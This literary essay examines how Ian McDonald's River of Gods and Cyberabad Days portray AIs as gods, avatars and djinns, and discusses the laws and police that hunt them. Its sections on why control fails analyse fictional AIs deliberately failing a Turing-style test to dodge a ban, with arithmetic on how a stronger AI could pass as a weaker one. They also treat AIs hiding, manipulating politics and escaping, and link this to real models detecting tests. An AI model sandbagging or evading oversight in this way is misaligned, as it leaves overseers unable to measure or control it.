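# Gods, avatars and djinns as images of AI in Ian McDonald's River of Gods and Cyberabad Days

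## The books, their future India and its artificial intelligences

*River of Gods* (2004) is a science-fiction novel by Ian McDonald, a British writer who lives in Northern Ireland. *Cyberabad Days* (2009) collects his shorter stories about the same future. Both books are set in and around an India that has broken up into rival states by 15 August 2047, the hundredth anniversary of its independence. Artificial intelligences run much of daily life there. McDonald spells "AI" as it sounds, "aeai", and uses the word for everything from a program that routes traffic to a mind far beyond any human one. A police force called the Krishna Cops hunts illegal aeais. The narrators and characters describe aeais as gods, avatars, demons and djinns.

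Simon & Schuster published *River of Gods* in Britain in 2004. It won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel and was nominated for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award, as a reviewer notes in Pyr's *India comes to San Antonio* (2006). Pyr published the American edition that year. Gollancz added the novel to its SF Masterworks series of classics in March 2020. Zeno Agency, McDonald's literary agents, announced this in *Ian McDonald's RIVER OF GODS is a now a SF Masterwork!*, which also describes *Cyberabad Days* as seven stories, with a new novella of 31,000 words. Two of the stories had already appeared in the magazine *Asimov's*. *The Little Goddess* (2005) is about a girl whom Nepal worships as a deity. *The Djinn's Wife* (2006), about a dancer who marries an aeai, won a Hugo in 2007.

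### How the novel began

In SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald*, McDonald traced the idea to a lunch in 1999 with his agent, John Richard Parker, and his then editor, John Jarrold. They were talking about Rudyard Kipling, whose *Kim* (1901) follows an orphan boy across British India as the disciple of a Tibetan lama and an apprentice spy. McDonald said that *Kim* was a great novel of India, an unfashionable view at the time, and that he would like to try a science-fiction equivalent. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Ian McDonald*, he again described a lunch with Jarrold, but gave as his models modern social novels such as Vikram Seth's *A Suitable Boy* and Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*. In both accounts, nobody had written the big science-fiction novel of India, as far as McDonald knew.

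McDonald also gave Lightspeed a more personal reason. He had lived through thirty years of civil, religious and political violence in Northern Ireland, and he is drawn to places where two religions or systems of belief meet, because the tension between them makes for stories. The India of these books has a Hindu majority, a Muslim minority and a new population of machines.

McDonald told de la Guardia, in *Sci-Fi Writer Ian McDonald Talks to CyberPunks.com*, that he pitched *River of Gods* in 1999 and that it was published in 2004. He spent most of that time on research, including a three-day voyage down the Ganges, camping on sandbars. The voyage ended at Varanasi, the Hindu holy city where most of the novel takes place. He began writing in 2003, after the trip. A further leg into Nepal, which he had thought of as an add-on, led to *The Little Goddess*.

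McDonald modelled the form on John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), which builds a crowded future out of many voices and documents. He split the story among nine or ten characters, including a gangster, a politician, a journalist and a Krishna Cop. In the interview with SFFWorld, he compared this method to the Indian fable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels one part and mistakes it for the whole. Several characters never learn what the conspiracy at the centre of the plot was. This limits how far a reader can trust any single statement about the aeais, since most of the information about them comes from someone with a partial view and often a motive to persuade.

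### A divided country without rain

India has split into about a dozen states, according to *What'll India look like in 2047?* (Shenoy, 2016). The two that matter most here are Bharat and Awadh. Bharat lies on the middle Ganges and has its capital at Varanasi. The Rana family rules it, with Sajida Rana as prime minister, and is building a new government quarter that is Asia's biggest building site. Awadh lies upstream and is governed from Delhi. One character says the two states are "seldom on speaking terms".

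Awadh and Bharat are quarrelling over water. The novel opens in the third year without a monsoon, and Bharat is close to war because Awadh has dammed the Ganges at Kunda Khadar. Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* page reprints the first chapter, in which hawkers in Varanasi sell water by the bottle, the cup and the sip. Every night five priests make an offering of fire to the river. A hotel pays each of them twenty thousand rupees a month for the show, and McDonald adds that the money does not make their prayers for rain any less zealous. Even people with no religion have started throwing rose petals on the water. Some years earlier, in *The Little Goddess*, crowds in Kathmandu fling water into the air before their child goddess so that she will send more. The people in these scenes worship at least partly because they want something they cannot get by ordinary means, and they go to whatever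 power might supply it.

Two other changes shape the stories. Men outnumber women four to one, so husbands now pay the dowry. The very rich buy genetic engineering for their children, who live twice as long as other people and age half as fast. These children are known as Brahmins, after the priestly caste.

### The aeais and their levels

Delhi alone has fifty million aeais, according to a passage from *The Djinn's Wife* that the blog oook.info quotes. They direct traffic, trade shares, keep the power and water running, tell fortunes, and deal with routine legal and medical business. People reach them through a palmer, a fingerless glove with a hook behind the ear that puts words, sounds and pictures straight into the wearer's head. Aeais also act in *Town and Country*, a soap opera that is the most popular programme in both countries. They play both the characters and the actors who supposedly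 play those characters, and who are the subject of celebrity gossip. The entrepreneurs who breed and keep aeais are called datarajas, from "raja", the Indian word for a king or prince.

An aeai's grade is its level. The main speaker on the subject in *The Little Goddess* is Ashok, a Delhi dataraja, who defines Level 2.8 as an aeai that can pass as human 99 percent of the time. The idea descends from the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. The two stories and a review of them mention these grades:

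| Grade | What the fiction tells about it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | Routers and maintenance robots, with little more than an animal's intelligence | oook.info, quoting *The Djinn's Wife* |
| 2.6 | An astrology program that can cast horoscopes and do nothing else | McDonald |
| 2.75 | The aeais that Ashok keeps in Delhi | McDonald |
| 2.8 | Passes as human 99 percent of the time | McDonald |
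| 2.85 | Specialist aeais that a smuggler carries into Varanasi | McDonald |
| 2.9 | Passes as human 99.99 percent of the time | oook.info, quoting *The Djinn's Wife* |
| Generation Three | Godlike, and in hiding | Vector |

Near the top of the scale, a Level 2.8 gives itself away one time in a hundred and a Level 2.9 one time in ten thousand, so a tenth of a level cuts failures a hundredfold. But the 2006 review in Vector, the magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, puts a Level 2.8's success rate at 95 percent, which would mean one failure in twenty.

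It is probably a mistake to read the scale too strictly. Ashok never says who the judges are or how long they get. He calls his Level 2.6 astrologer "not very smart, really", and it cannot answer the narrator when she speaks to it, which is odd for an aeai just below the grades that pass as human. A score for passing as human also stops at 100 percent, so it cannot rank a mind that is better than human. That may be why the most powerful aeais, the ones the novel's characters have most reason to call gods, have a separate name, Generation Three.

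### What the Hamilton Acts forbid

The Hamilton Acts are American laws that ban aeais above a set level, and the United States presses other countries to adopt them. The Acts make it a crime to keep or carry such an aeai, and the Krishna Cops destroy any they find.

The sources disagree about the level above which AIs are banned. McDonald gives a different figure for each country. In Awadh, shortly before the law arrives, Ashok has heard that the ban will cover "everything above level 2.5". Bharat never signs the Acts but passes a compromise that bans everything over Level 2.8 and licenses the rest. Reviewers tend to give one figure for all of the fiction. Vector puts Awadh's limit at 2.8, and Shenoy puts it at Level 3. Grant's review, *A journey into India's future* (2006), attributes the ban to the United Nations.

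The plot of *The Little Goddess* suggests that the lower figure, 2.5, is the right one for Awadh, although Ashok is only repeating a rumour. He pays the narrator to smuggle his aeais from Delhi to Varanasi, and he mentions grades of 2.6 and 2.75 for them. If Awadh banned only aeais above 2.8, these would be legal in Delhi and he would have no reason to move them. If Awadh's limit is 2.5 and Bharat's is 2.8, a program graded between the two is illegal in Delhi but can be licensed in Varanasi.

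The reader learns of American motives mostly from Ashok, who is hardly neutral. He complains that the Americans call aeais a "mockery of a human soul" and regard his own as the "sperm of Shaitan" (Satan in Arabic). He also says that the Americans depend on Indian Level 2.8s for cryptography. Grant describes a more practical fear, that the machines will outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. The objections behind the Acts are therefore both religious and about survival, and the books do not neatly separate the two.

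Awadh signs the Acts for the sake of trade. Ashok is sure that it never will, since software is the country's main business and one district of Delhi has more graduates than all of California. The narrator, a teenager who has been reading the opinion columns, correctly expects the government to give way in exchange for favoured-nation status, which would bring better terms of trade with the United States. On the last morning of Ashok's operation, parliament is due to vote on the Acts at ten o'clock, and the prime minister and the American ambassador are to announce the trade package at noon. Water is also a factor. Ashok asks who will have more influence with the politicians, a software man with suspect aeais or a family building a dam to secure its water for fifty years. The narrator's age puts the vote in about 2045, so the law is still new when the novel begins.

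Bharat has the opposite interest. By Ashok's estimate, a quarter of its foreign exchange comes from licensing *Town and Country*, and aeais generate every second of the programme. A full ban would wreck that industry, while open defiance would antagonise Washington. Bharat therefore compromises by setting a high limit, licensing everything below it, and posting Krishna Cops at the airports and railway stations. The narrator compares this to holding back the Ganges with one's fingers. Generation Three aeais are illegal in Bharat as well, but Vector describes them taking refuge in the country's data-havens, computer stores that offer shelter from other countries' laws, and treats their flight there as what drives the novel.

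### The religious words

Hinduism has many gods, male (*deva*) and female (*devi*), and many Hindus understand them as forms of a single ultimate reality. Worshippers deal with them directly, through images, offerings and requests. The three chief gods form the Trimurti: Brahma, who creates the world, Vishnu, who preserves it, and Shiva, who destroys it. McDonald had this arrangement in mind when he designed his aeais, with small gods adding up to larger ones and the "big three" at the top.

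An avatar is a form in which a god comes down into the world. The best-known avatars are those of Vishnu, including Krishna, so the Krishna Cops have the name of a god in human form. In computing, an avatar is a figure that represents a user or a program. McDonald can use both senses at once because an aeai needs a form that people can see or hear in order to talk to them. The narrator of *The Little Goddess* calls the astrology program in her head an avatar and, immediately afterwards, a demon.

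In Islam, djinns are beings made of fire, usually unseen, who have wills of their own and can do people good or harm. *The Djinn's Wife* adds aeais as a third kind of creature, made from "word" as djinns are made from fire and humans from clay. Stanford University Press' *Excerpt from the Introduction for Jinnealogy* describes a living tradition at the ruins of Firoz Shah Kotla, in the middle of modern Delhi, where people gather on Thursdays to light candles and leave petitions for a Muslim saint who is also a djinn.

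A Kumari is a young girl in Nepal whom people worship as a living goddess. In McDonald's version, she must show thirty-two signs of perfection and sit unmoved through a night of animal slaughter. She then lives in a palace in Kathmandu as the goddess Taleju, leaves it six times a year, and may not touch the ground outside. If she loses a single drop of blood, she stops being a goddess and goes home to her village.

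The Hindu and Muslim imagery in these books largely follows their settings. *River of Gods* takes place mostly in Varanasi, Shiva's city, and draws mainly on the Hindu gods. The story about a djinn is set in Delhi, a city with Mughal gardens and a great mosque, though *The Little Goddess* also brings a Hindu deity to live there. The official word for destroying an illegal aeai is "excommunication", the Christian term for shutting a person out of the church.

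## The Hindu pantheon as a model of superhuman intelligence

McDonald read a good deal about artificial intelligence for *River of Gods*, but he was not convinced by the usual picture of it as a tiny human being, a brain in a box that would think as people do and about the same things. In his interview with Lightspeed, he explained why and how he came to use the Hindu gods as his model instead.

### From a brain in a box to a pantheon

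McDonald's argument begins with the human body and the particular physical and social surroundings in which human intelligence evolved. In his view, those surroundings account for everything that makes people human. A program without a body has none of the same constraints. If it thought like a person anyway, it would only be copying a human mind, and McDonald did not count such a copy as an intelligence in its own right.

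McDonald then considered the constraints on a program. A person's mind stays in one place at a time, and the information in it degrades. A program can move only if somebody carries the computer or it copies itself to another machine, but it can make endless copies. He expected these different conditions to produce a different kind of mind.

The more McDonald thought about aeais, his fictional AIs, the more they reminded him of the Hindu pantheon as he understood it, in which small gods add up to the Trimurti and the Trimurti divides back into them. A huge aeai might likewise consist of thousands of smaller ones, none of them fully conscious of belonging to something larger.

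If surroundings shape minds, software probably need not think like a person, but it does not follow that a great aeai would consist of thousands of lesser ones. Copying produces many instances of the same program, whereas the gods in a pantheon differ and have different jobs. McDonald did not claim to have proved that it would, and said only that the parallel "pleased me aesthetically". He found a similar image for *The Dervish House* (2010), his novel about nanotechnology in Turkey, in Jewish micrography he had seen at the British Museum, where a large Hebrew letter is made of smaller letters, which are made of still smaller ones. He seems to like images of big things made from small ones, and to look for a version that suits the setting.

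McDonald called the pantheon a non-Western model, but the underlying idea also has a Western version. Marvin Minsky, one of the American founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the human mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. Hinduism gave McDonald a cast of gods with names, ranks and tempers, which is more useful to a novelist than a set of anonymous processes.

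### One mind behind a soap opera

The soap opera *Town and Country* is the novel's fullest example of a mind with many parts. McDonald told SFFWorld that the gossip about its invented actors matters as much as the show itself. A single superintelligent aeai is behind both the characters and the actors. As Vector explains, they and the show are parts of this aeai, which uses them to understand how people make stories of their lives. Presumably it can try out a plot or a celebrity scandal and watch how millions of viewers react.

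Najia Askarzadah, a Swedish-Afghan journalist, gets closest to this mind. The most popular soap actor in Bharat tells her that any aeai able to pass a Turing test is "smart enough to know to fail it", a line that Shenoy picks out as important and that Najia does not understand at the time. If this is true, a low grade could belong to a simple program or to a clever one hiding its intelligence, and the law that depends on the grades would miss the aeais it most needs to catch.

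In his Strange Horizons review of the novel, Mark Teppo describes another early interview, in which an aeai's avatar tells Najia "I am made of memory" and asks how that differs from her own identity. Much later, an aeai shows her a part of her childhood that she had suppressed. In the passage Teppo quotes, she considers whether it did this out of cruelty or to gain time, and decides it was curious. She pictures it as "a djinn made of stories" that wanted something it had not made up itself. The description fits the aeai behind *Town and Country*, because everything it normally handles is its own invention and Najia's memory came from outside.

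Oddly, the novel calls this aeai a djinn, although its model of AI is Hindu. The word is probably Najia's, since her family background is Afghan, and the same sentence gives the djinn "mandalas", the sacred diagrams of Hinduism and Buddhism. Elsewhere she uses a European image. Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald's River of Gods* quotes her memory of a babysitter's tale about fairy realms that nest inside one another like Russian dolls, except that each is bigger than the one around it. The reviewer reads this as a picture of many universes. It also fits *Town and Country*, where a character contains an actor and the actor contains a mind far larger than either.

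It is hard to say how much larger these minds are than ours. Teppo reports that a Generation Three aeai has an "existential framework" more than twenty thousand times higher than the human baseline, but it is unclear what that number measures. If it means twenty thousand times a person's speed or memory, it describes a bigger brain in a bigger box, which is the idea McDonald set out to avoid. Teppo also explains that these minds are legions of nodes acting together, while a human being has a single point of view. The figure may therefore be closer to a count of parts than a measure of intelligence, although this is a guess.

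### Aj and the two kinds of avatar

Aj, short for Ajmer Rao, is a teenage girl looking for her biological parents. She meets Thomas Lull, an American AI scientist who disappeared four years earlier after apparently losing a fight against the laws restricting aeais. He is hiding in a village in South India and feels bound to protect her. Aj can see into strangers' lives, including their pasts and futures, and she controls machines without effort. The blogger couchtomoon (2015) notes in *Rich and Dazzling* that she can stop an army of robots with one hand. Inside an asteroid, American astronauts find an object older than the Solar System that contains images of her face, Lull's and two others.

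*Vector* describes Aj, like the soap opera *Town and Country*, as a tool for aeais trying to understand humanity. The review refers to aeais in the plural and does not name the one that made her. McDonald later gave almost the same name, A.J. Rao, to the aeai diplomat in *The Djinn's Wife*, who also acts in the soap opera. He may be hinting that the two characters are connected, or he may just have liked the name.

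The aeais have many avatars in the computing sense, and Michael, a Goodreads reader, describes them using these to influence politics. Aj is closer to an avatar in the Hindu sense because she has a body and lives among people. McDonald's argument that bodies and places make people what they are suggests why the aeais would want someone like her. If he is right, a soap opera can teach an aeai how people talk about their lives, but not what it is like to live a human life.

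Aj does not seem to know what she is, which has a famous precedent in the *Ramayana*, one of the two great Sanskrit epics. Rama thinks of himself as a man until the gods tell him that he is Vishnu. Aj differs from a Hindu avatar in her purpose. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna explains that he takes birth whenever the right order of the world declines, in order to restore it. The aeais send Aj to find things out, because they are powerful but do not understand the people around them.

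One part of the novel is titled "Kalki", the name of Vishnu's final human incarnation, as The Varsity (2022) notes in a review of another novel. Tradition expects Kalki to come at the end of the present age. The title may refer to Aj, and perhaps also to the crisis around her, in which one kind of intelligence threatens to overtake another.

### How well the model fits Hindu thought

In McDonald's model, the small gods come first and the great ones are made out of them. Many Hindu traditions reverse this order. Advaita Vedanta, an influential school of philosophy, teaches that there is one reality, Brahman, which has no parts, and that gods and people are forms in which it appears. An aeai mind assembled from thousands of programs depends on them, so destroying enough of them destroys the mind, whereas Brahman loses nothing when one of its forms disappears.

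In the *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad*, one of the oldest Hindu philosophical texts, a questioner repeatedly asks the sage Yajnavalkya how many gods there are. He first answers 3,306, then thirty-three, six, three, two, one and a half, and finally one. The sequence superficially resembles McDonald's pyramid, but Yajnavalkya explains the thousands as powers of the thirty-three, not as parts from which the thirty-three are built.

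The *Devi Mahatmya*, a central text for worshippers of the Goddess, supports McDonald better. The gods cannot defeat a buffalo demon, so they pool their fiery energy, which forms a more powerful goddess who can. Later in the text, however, she draws the other goddesses back into herself and declares that she is the only one there is.

McDonald's account of the aeais' ignorance fits Advaita better than his account of their construction. His lesser aeais do not fully know that they belong to a larger mind, and Advaita likewise holds that ordinary people do not realise that they are Brahman. Discovering this is the goal of life for a follower of Advaita, whereas an aeai soap actor in Bharat would mainly learn who employs it.

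His "big three" also simplify what most Hindus practise by placing Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva, the Trimurti, jointly at the top. Worshippers of Vishnu generally regard Vishnu as supreme, worshippers of Shiva say the same of Shiva, and few temples are dedicated to Brahma.

McDonald seems to have known about the doctrine of one reality. Shenoy, an Indian critic, points out that Part Two of the novel is called "Sat Chid Ekam Brahma", a Sanskrit phrase describing Brahman as being, consciousness and one. McDonald apparently took from Hinduism the arrangement that suited his AIs and used the rest for atmosphere.

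### How alien the aeais are

McDonald used the Hindu pantheon as a model to get away from AIs that resemble people. Anders Monsen, who reviewed *River of Gods* in 2007 for the libertarian newsletter *Prometheus*, thought he never managed it. Monsen wrote that McDonald makes much of the theory that AIs will not think like humans, yet his AIs act like humans, or like the gods and monsters of mythology, which people based on human emotions.

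The Hindu pantheon gives McDonald a model for a strange kind of intelligence, with many minds inside one, but its gods also have desires and grudges, and it is difficult to borrow the structure without them. A reader on Worlds Without End saw the borrowing as a strength because it is a reminder that people have been imagining other ways of thinking for millennia. That is true, although they often imagined more powerful versions of themselves.

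Monsen's objection works less well against *Town and Country*. McDonald started from the premise that surroundings shape a mind, and this aeai's surroundings consist of plots, gossip and audiences, so its interest in drama is unsurprising. But the premise does not explain the longing Najia describes for something real after so much invention, which is a recognisably human complaint, and particularly a novelist's.

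Najia is also not a neutral observer, because she finds stories for a living. In a scene that a reader quotes on TinyCat, a library catalogue site, she realises that she loves the way events around her look like an action film, and has to remind herself that "Life is not drama." She might well see a fellow storyteller in a machine whose real motives were quite different. Michael, the Goodreads reader, found the aeais' own lives "inscrutable and hidden" by comparison with the human drama. But Vector's account of what the aeai is doing largely agrees with Najia's, which weakens this defence. If McDonald wanted readers to think that she had misunderstood the aeai, he hinted at it very subtly.

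### An outsider's use of Hinduism

Some readers object to the model because a British novelist is using it. The literary critic Edward Said used the word "Orientalism" for the Western habit of portraying Asia as exotic, irrational and unchanging, and a British novel that presents AIs in India as gods is clearly open to that criticism. Some of the praise for the book reinforces the objection. Teppo thought India well suited to the subject partly because of its "ready acceptance of supernatural beings", a large generalisation about more than a billion people.

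In *River of Gods by Ian McDonald* (Kriti's Book Log, 2012), an Indian reader loved the novel's science fiction but found its India unsettling. She wrote that caste was already fading from everyday speech, so its large role in 2047 seemed strange. She found the slang, names and behaviour almost right, which made the errors more obvious. The portrayal of "an extremely Hindu nation" where people hate Muslims and a fundamentalist party threatens the government also disturbed her. She did not think India's Hindu parties had so much influence.

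Her political objection has aged badly, since the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party won an outright majority in the 2014 national election. The election has no bearing on her objections to the language and manners, but other Indian readers disagree with her about those too. Shenoy, "speaking as an Indian", wrote that McDonald had researched the country's culture and philosophies, and a columnist for the Indian newspaper Business Standard called his vision of 2047 "riveting and eerily plausible".

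Suparno Banerjee, who has written most directly on the question, appears to have shifted his view. His doctoral dissertation, *Other tomorrows* (2010), read McDonald among several British and American authors. It concluded that such works mostly impose Western stereotypes on India and that Indian writers working in English could best project the country's future. His article *Crossing the Border* (2016), in *Science Fiction Studies*, argued that McDonald's two books depart from the Orientalism of mainstream Western science fiction. He granted that they have flaws but defended their approach as empathetic. The change is smaller than it looks, since the dissertation's summary allows for exceptions and does not single McDonald out.

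Banerjee also warned against relying too heavily on "native informants", people whose background is supposed to make them authorities on a culture. Kriti and Shenoy, for example, are both Indian and both read the novel carefully, but they disagree, so a foreigner who wanted an Indian verdict on it could pick either.

Some complaints do not depend on whether the details are accurate. Danny Yee, in a hostile 2006 review on his own site, called the scenes of Indian culture "largely decorative". This is unfair to the pantheon, at least, because the *Town and Country* plot depends on the idea of one mind with many parts. A better objection, from couchtomoon, is that "technology happens to India" in the novel and India does little to shape it. She expected a subculture of young people taking robots apart and rebuilding them. Bharat's soap opera and the datarajas who breed aeais are counterexamples,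 but the book does leave much of the explaining of the machines to two Americans, Lull and his former colleague Lisa Durnau.

Dan Hartland, reviewing *Cyberabad Days* for Strange Horizons, argued more gently that McDonald's books are about India but not of it. He compared them with the stories of Vandana Singh, who was born in New Delhi and reworks Indian myth from within. In his view, McDonald simply uses India for his own ends but is saved by knowing it. In one of the stories, *Kyle Meets the River*, an American consultant's son finds that nothing in the country connects with his life but still thinks it is very cool.

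McDonald told SFFWorld that the general opinion among Indian readers was "not bad for a firangi" (foreigner). He had also come across a long online argument about what right a Westerner had to write about Indian culture, and he complained that the participants had not read the book. He answered that he was the one living in the British Empire's last colony. That may explain his sympathies, but growing up near Belfast would not have taught him about caste or the Trimurti. He was more convincing when he admitted that the argument had made him think about what he writes.

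A film producer had told McDonald, wryly, that he had covered the subject so thoroughly that nobody else would tackle it for quite a while. McDonald said he did not want to discourage Indian writers, and that India was a big country. Indian novelists have also put the gods into science fiction. In *Gods of War Toke While Riding a Vimana*, Sami Ahmad Khan examined three such novels in English and found that they rework Hindu mythology to criticise present conditions.

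## Krishna Cops and the machines that escape them

Mr. Nandha, one of the main characters in *River of Gods*, is a Krishna Cop in Varanasi whose job is to "excommunicate" illegal aeais. He carries what Mark Teppo, in his Strange Horizons review, calls a "god gun", which holds digital versions of Hindu deities and can bring down both people and machines.

### Nandha's gods

Shenoy names four of these deities, Saraswati, Ganesha, Kali and Indra, and explains that they are aeais too, more powerful than the ones Nandha hunts. In Hindu tradition Saraswati is the goddess of learning, Ganesha removes obstacles, Kali slays demons and Indra fights with a thunderbolt. Grant reports only that Nandha's software can incapacitate or destroy an aeai. Guessing from the names alone, Saraswati might identify a suspect, Ganesha get past its defences, Kali erase it and Indra burn out the hardware.

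The Krishna Cops' arsenal is awkward because they need aeais stronger than the ones they hunt, so they have to keep minds much like those of their quarry. Nobody seems to be hunting Saraswati, for example, which is one of the force's own aeais.

The Krishna Cops in *The Little Goddess* also use robots, which are too stupid to fall under the ban. A character describes similar machines in Kathmandu as clever enough to fly and hunt "and not much else". Such robots behead a would-be suicide bomber and a fleeing girl, while the smuggled aeais that the law would destroy diagnose a sick baby and find the fault in a broken-down bus. Nobody in the story remarks on this, but a level measures how well a machine imitates a person, which a machine does not need to do to kill someone.

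"Excommunication" is a poor word for what the Krishna Cops do to aeais. The Catholic Church excommunicates people by barring them from the sacraments. It regards this as a medicinal penalty, meant to make the offender repent, and lifts it if they do. An excommunicated aeai is destroyed, so it has no chance to repent. The word also implies that the aeai once belonged to something, since a church can expel only its members. McDonald could have used an Indian term, because Hindu communities had their own custom of casting people out of their caste. He may have preferred the Christian one because the law is American, or because it makes killing an aeai sound like an official decision.

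*The Little Goddess* also describes the scanners at Varanasi station in religious terms. The narrator sees the Krishna Cops pass their gloved hands over the passengers "like blessings", and she knows that what they find could get her skull opened.

### What Nandha thinks he is hunting

A reader on the library catalogue site LibraryCat quotes a scene that shows what Nandha thinks of this religious language. An aeai is in a factory, and a worker has panicked and run into the alley to his death. When a police sergeant reports that the man was shouting about a djinn, Nandha thinks, "You call it djinn", and then, "I call it meme."

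The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for an idea that spreads by copying itself from mind to mind. Nandha's examples begin with jokes, rumours, customs and nursery rhymes and go on to gods, demons and djinns. He is sure the thing in the factory is not a spirit of flame, but he classes it as a "non-material replicator", which puts it in the same category as the gods.

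Teppo calls Nandha "the non-believer". In his reading, Nandha is the man closest to the divine, but he chooses to see what he pursues as a threat to his world and fails to acknowledge that it is sacred. As his private life breaks down, he concentrates harder on his duties. In Teppo's account, the other characters find ways to rescue themselves from their sins once the rains reach Varanasi, but Nandha does not.

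The factory scene complicates this reading, because it shows that Nandha has considered the question Teppo thinks he missed. Nandha has noticed that aeais resemble gods, and his explanation is that both are patterns that copy themselves through whatever will carry them. He concludes that neither is supernatural. His theory is flawed, since the Generation Three aeais plainly want things, while a nursery rhyme, which is also a pattern that gets copied, does not.

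He also has good reason to see a threat. A blog review, *2004 BSFA* (2011), notes hints in the novel that powerful aeais are manipulating all of the human characters. Those characters live through a scandal around the prime minister's closest adviser, the prime minister's assassination, the fall of the government, and riots against Muslims and "nutes", people who have given up their gender through surgery. It is hard to say how much of this the aeais intended. Even if they caused only a small part of it, a policeman could not do his job well if he saw them only as sacred.

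In Hindu tradition, a god can be both sacred and threatening, but Teppo treats the two as alternatives. In the eleventh chapter of the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna asks to see Krishna's divine form. He sees armies rushing into its burning mouths and begs Krishna to return to his familiar shape. Arjuna is terrified because he has recognised the god. If Nandha were a believer, he might well be more afraid of the Generation Three aeais.

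According to Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!*, the main aeai calls itself Brahman, the one reality. Yet the aeai has to hide from an armed civil servant, who could not harm the real Brahman.

### The case for the ban and the case against it

The religious case for the Hamilton Acts comes from two phrases that the dataraja Ashok attributes to the Americans, "mockery of a human soul" and "sperm of Shaitan". The first implies that an AI is a fake, which behaves like a person but has nobody inside, and that it offends against the real souls it imitates. The second treats the AI as a real being, but one descended from Satan.

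The two objections would also justify different laws. Someone who objected only to the mockery could tolerate an aeai that never passed for human, so a limit based on that test suits this view quite well. Someone who believed in the bad father would presumably want to destroy the astrology program too. But both phrases come from Ashok, who is about to lose his business and is probably paraphrasing for effect, since few American politicians would use the word "Shaitan".

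Religious objections to aeais come from Nepal as well as America. In Kathmandu, one of the Kumari's attendants catches her with a palmer. The attendant recoils from it as if it were a poisonous snake and calls it "pollution". A colleague had predicted that she would think it unclean. Her complaint is about ritual purity, so she would object to an aeai of any level, whether or not it had a soul.

Ashok tells the Americans that a ban would be "the end of the economy" in Awadh, and the aeais that the narrator later smuggles for him show what he means. They include accountants, tax consultants, counsellors, a wedding planner and an air traffic controller. A few are soldiers, but most of the aeais the law bans do office work. Ashok also argues that the Americans rely on Awadh's cryptography, but this defence fails because the United States can offer the whole country a trade deal.

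Neither the commercial nor the religious argument takes account of what the aeais want. Grant treats their survival as central to the novel and suggests that they can stand for any group that suffers discrimination. This reading works well enough for an aeai accountant that has harmed nobody but badly for Generation Three, because prejudice usually exaggerates the power of the people it targets, and the American fear that machines will outstrip their makers is correct here. The novel also includes real minorities, whom mobs in Varanasi attack even though these groups pose no comparable danger.

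### Why control fails

Borders are the simplest problem for the Krishna Cops. Awadh and Bharat set different limits on aeais, and Generation Three aeais shelter in Bharat's data-havens. In *The Little Goddess*, the Krishna Cops at Varanasi airport close in on a nervous young man who has already got through security in Delhi with two Level 2.85 aeais on his palmer. While they are busy with him, the narrator walks past with aeais hidden in her skull. Smuggling continues even as enforcement gets harsher. On her last trip, every second passenger off the train from Delhi looks to her like a smuggler, and rumour in Delhi has it that the police will monitor palmer files and that children's aeai toys are now illegal.

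Bharat also needs the industry it polices. The superintelligent aeai behind *Town and Country* is on television every day, earning foreign currency. To remove it, the government would have to take the country's favourite programme off the air.

More police would not help with the third weakness, which the novel's most quoted line describes. The soap actor tells Najia, "Any aeai smart enough to pass a Turing test is smart enough to know ..." Shenoy gives this wording. Goodreads' *Turing Test Quotes* page has "AI" in square brackets, which usually means that someone has replaced the original word, so McDonald almost certainly wrote "aeai".

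Taken literally, the line claims too much. A machine has to be good at conversation to pass, but to fail on purpose it also has to know what the test is for and care about the result. Before the Hamilton Acts, a high level was something for a dataraja to boast about, but afterwards it is a death sentence for the aeai. The Acts therefore give the cleverest aeais a reason to spoil the measurement the Acts depend on.

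The test would be unreliable even if every aeai did its best. A Level 2.8, which slips about once in a hundred conversations, has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred without a mistake, while a Level 2.9 has a 99 percent chance. An examiner who saw a perfect score could not be confident which of the two had produced it. The stronger aeai would need to make only about one deliberate mistake in every hundred conversations to pass as a legal Level 2.8 in Bharat. The test can therefore prove that a machine has at least a certain level of ability, but never that it has no more.

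A real, though weaker, parallel now exists. During safety tests, some recent AI models have written that they are probably being tested. This is not the same as failing a test on purpose, but a machine has to detect a test before it can do that.

Shenoy and Irenees both compare the Krishna Cops to the blade runners of Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), who hunt artificial people and call killing them "retirement". But blade runners catch suspects who fail to react as humans do, while an aeai is in trouble if it reacts too much like a human. An aeai can therefore try to pass by acting stupid, which is much easier than faking human reactions it doesn't have.

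### A way out of the universe

Hiding protects the Generation Three aeais only while Bharat holds out against Washington. Teppo describes the novel's human stories as a canvas on which "the gods seek to chart their own salvation". The aeais' salvation is to leave for another universe, and an electricity company provides the means.

Ray Power belongs to a rich family in Bharat. Its head, Ranjit Ray, gives up the company for a life of religious renunciation, and his son Vishram comes home from a struggling career as a stand-up comedian in Scotland to take over. Vishram learns that the company is about to harvest zero-point energy from other universes. In physics, zero-point energy is the energy a system still has in its lowest possible energy state. Nobody can normally extract it, because the system has no lower state to drop to. At least in fiction, a universe with a higher minimum energy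 than ours would solve this problem, because energy could flow from that universe into ours.

The work requires a particle collider, which Ranjit Ray built with the help of a secretive investment firm called Odeco. The LibraryCat reader who quotes the factory scene lists Odeco among those who might be manipulating everyone. An investor interested in electricity would care only about what comes in through the opening. The aeais are made of information and do not need a ship, so it matters to them that something can also go out.

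The object in space is part of the same plot. According to another LibraryCat reader, the asteroid Darnley 285 has repeatedly been on course to hit the Earth, and an unidentified force has changed its orbit each time. The grey sphere at its core is called the Tabernacle, after the tent in which God lived among the Israelites in the Book of Exodus. Shenoy calls the sphere an AI construct, and Green Man Review adds that it appears to foretell the history and future of the universe. Its images show Aj, Lull and his former colleague Lisa Durnau, who goes to India to look for him because of its message.

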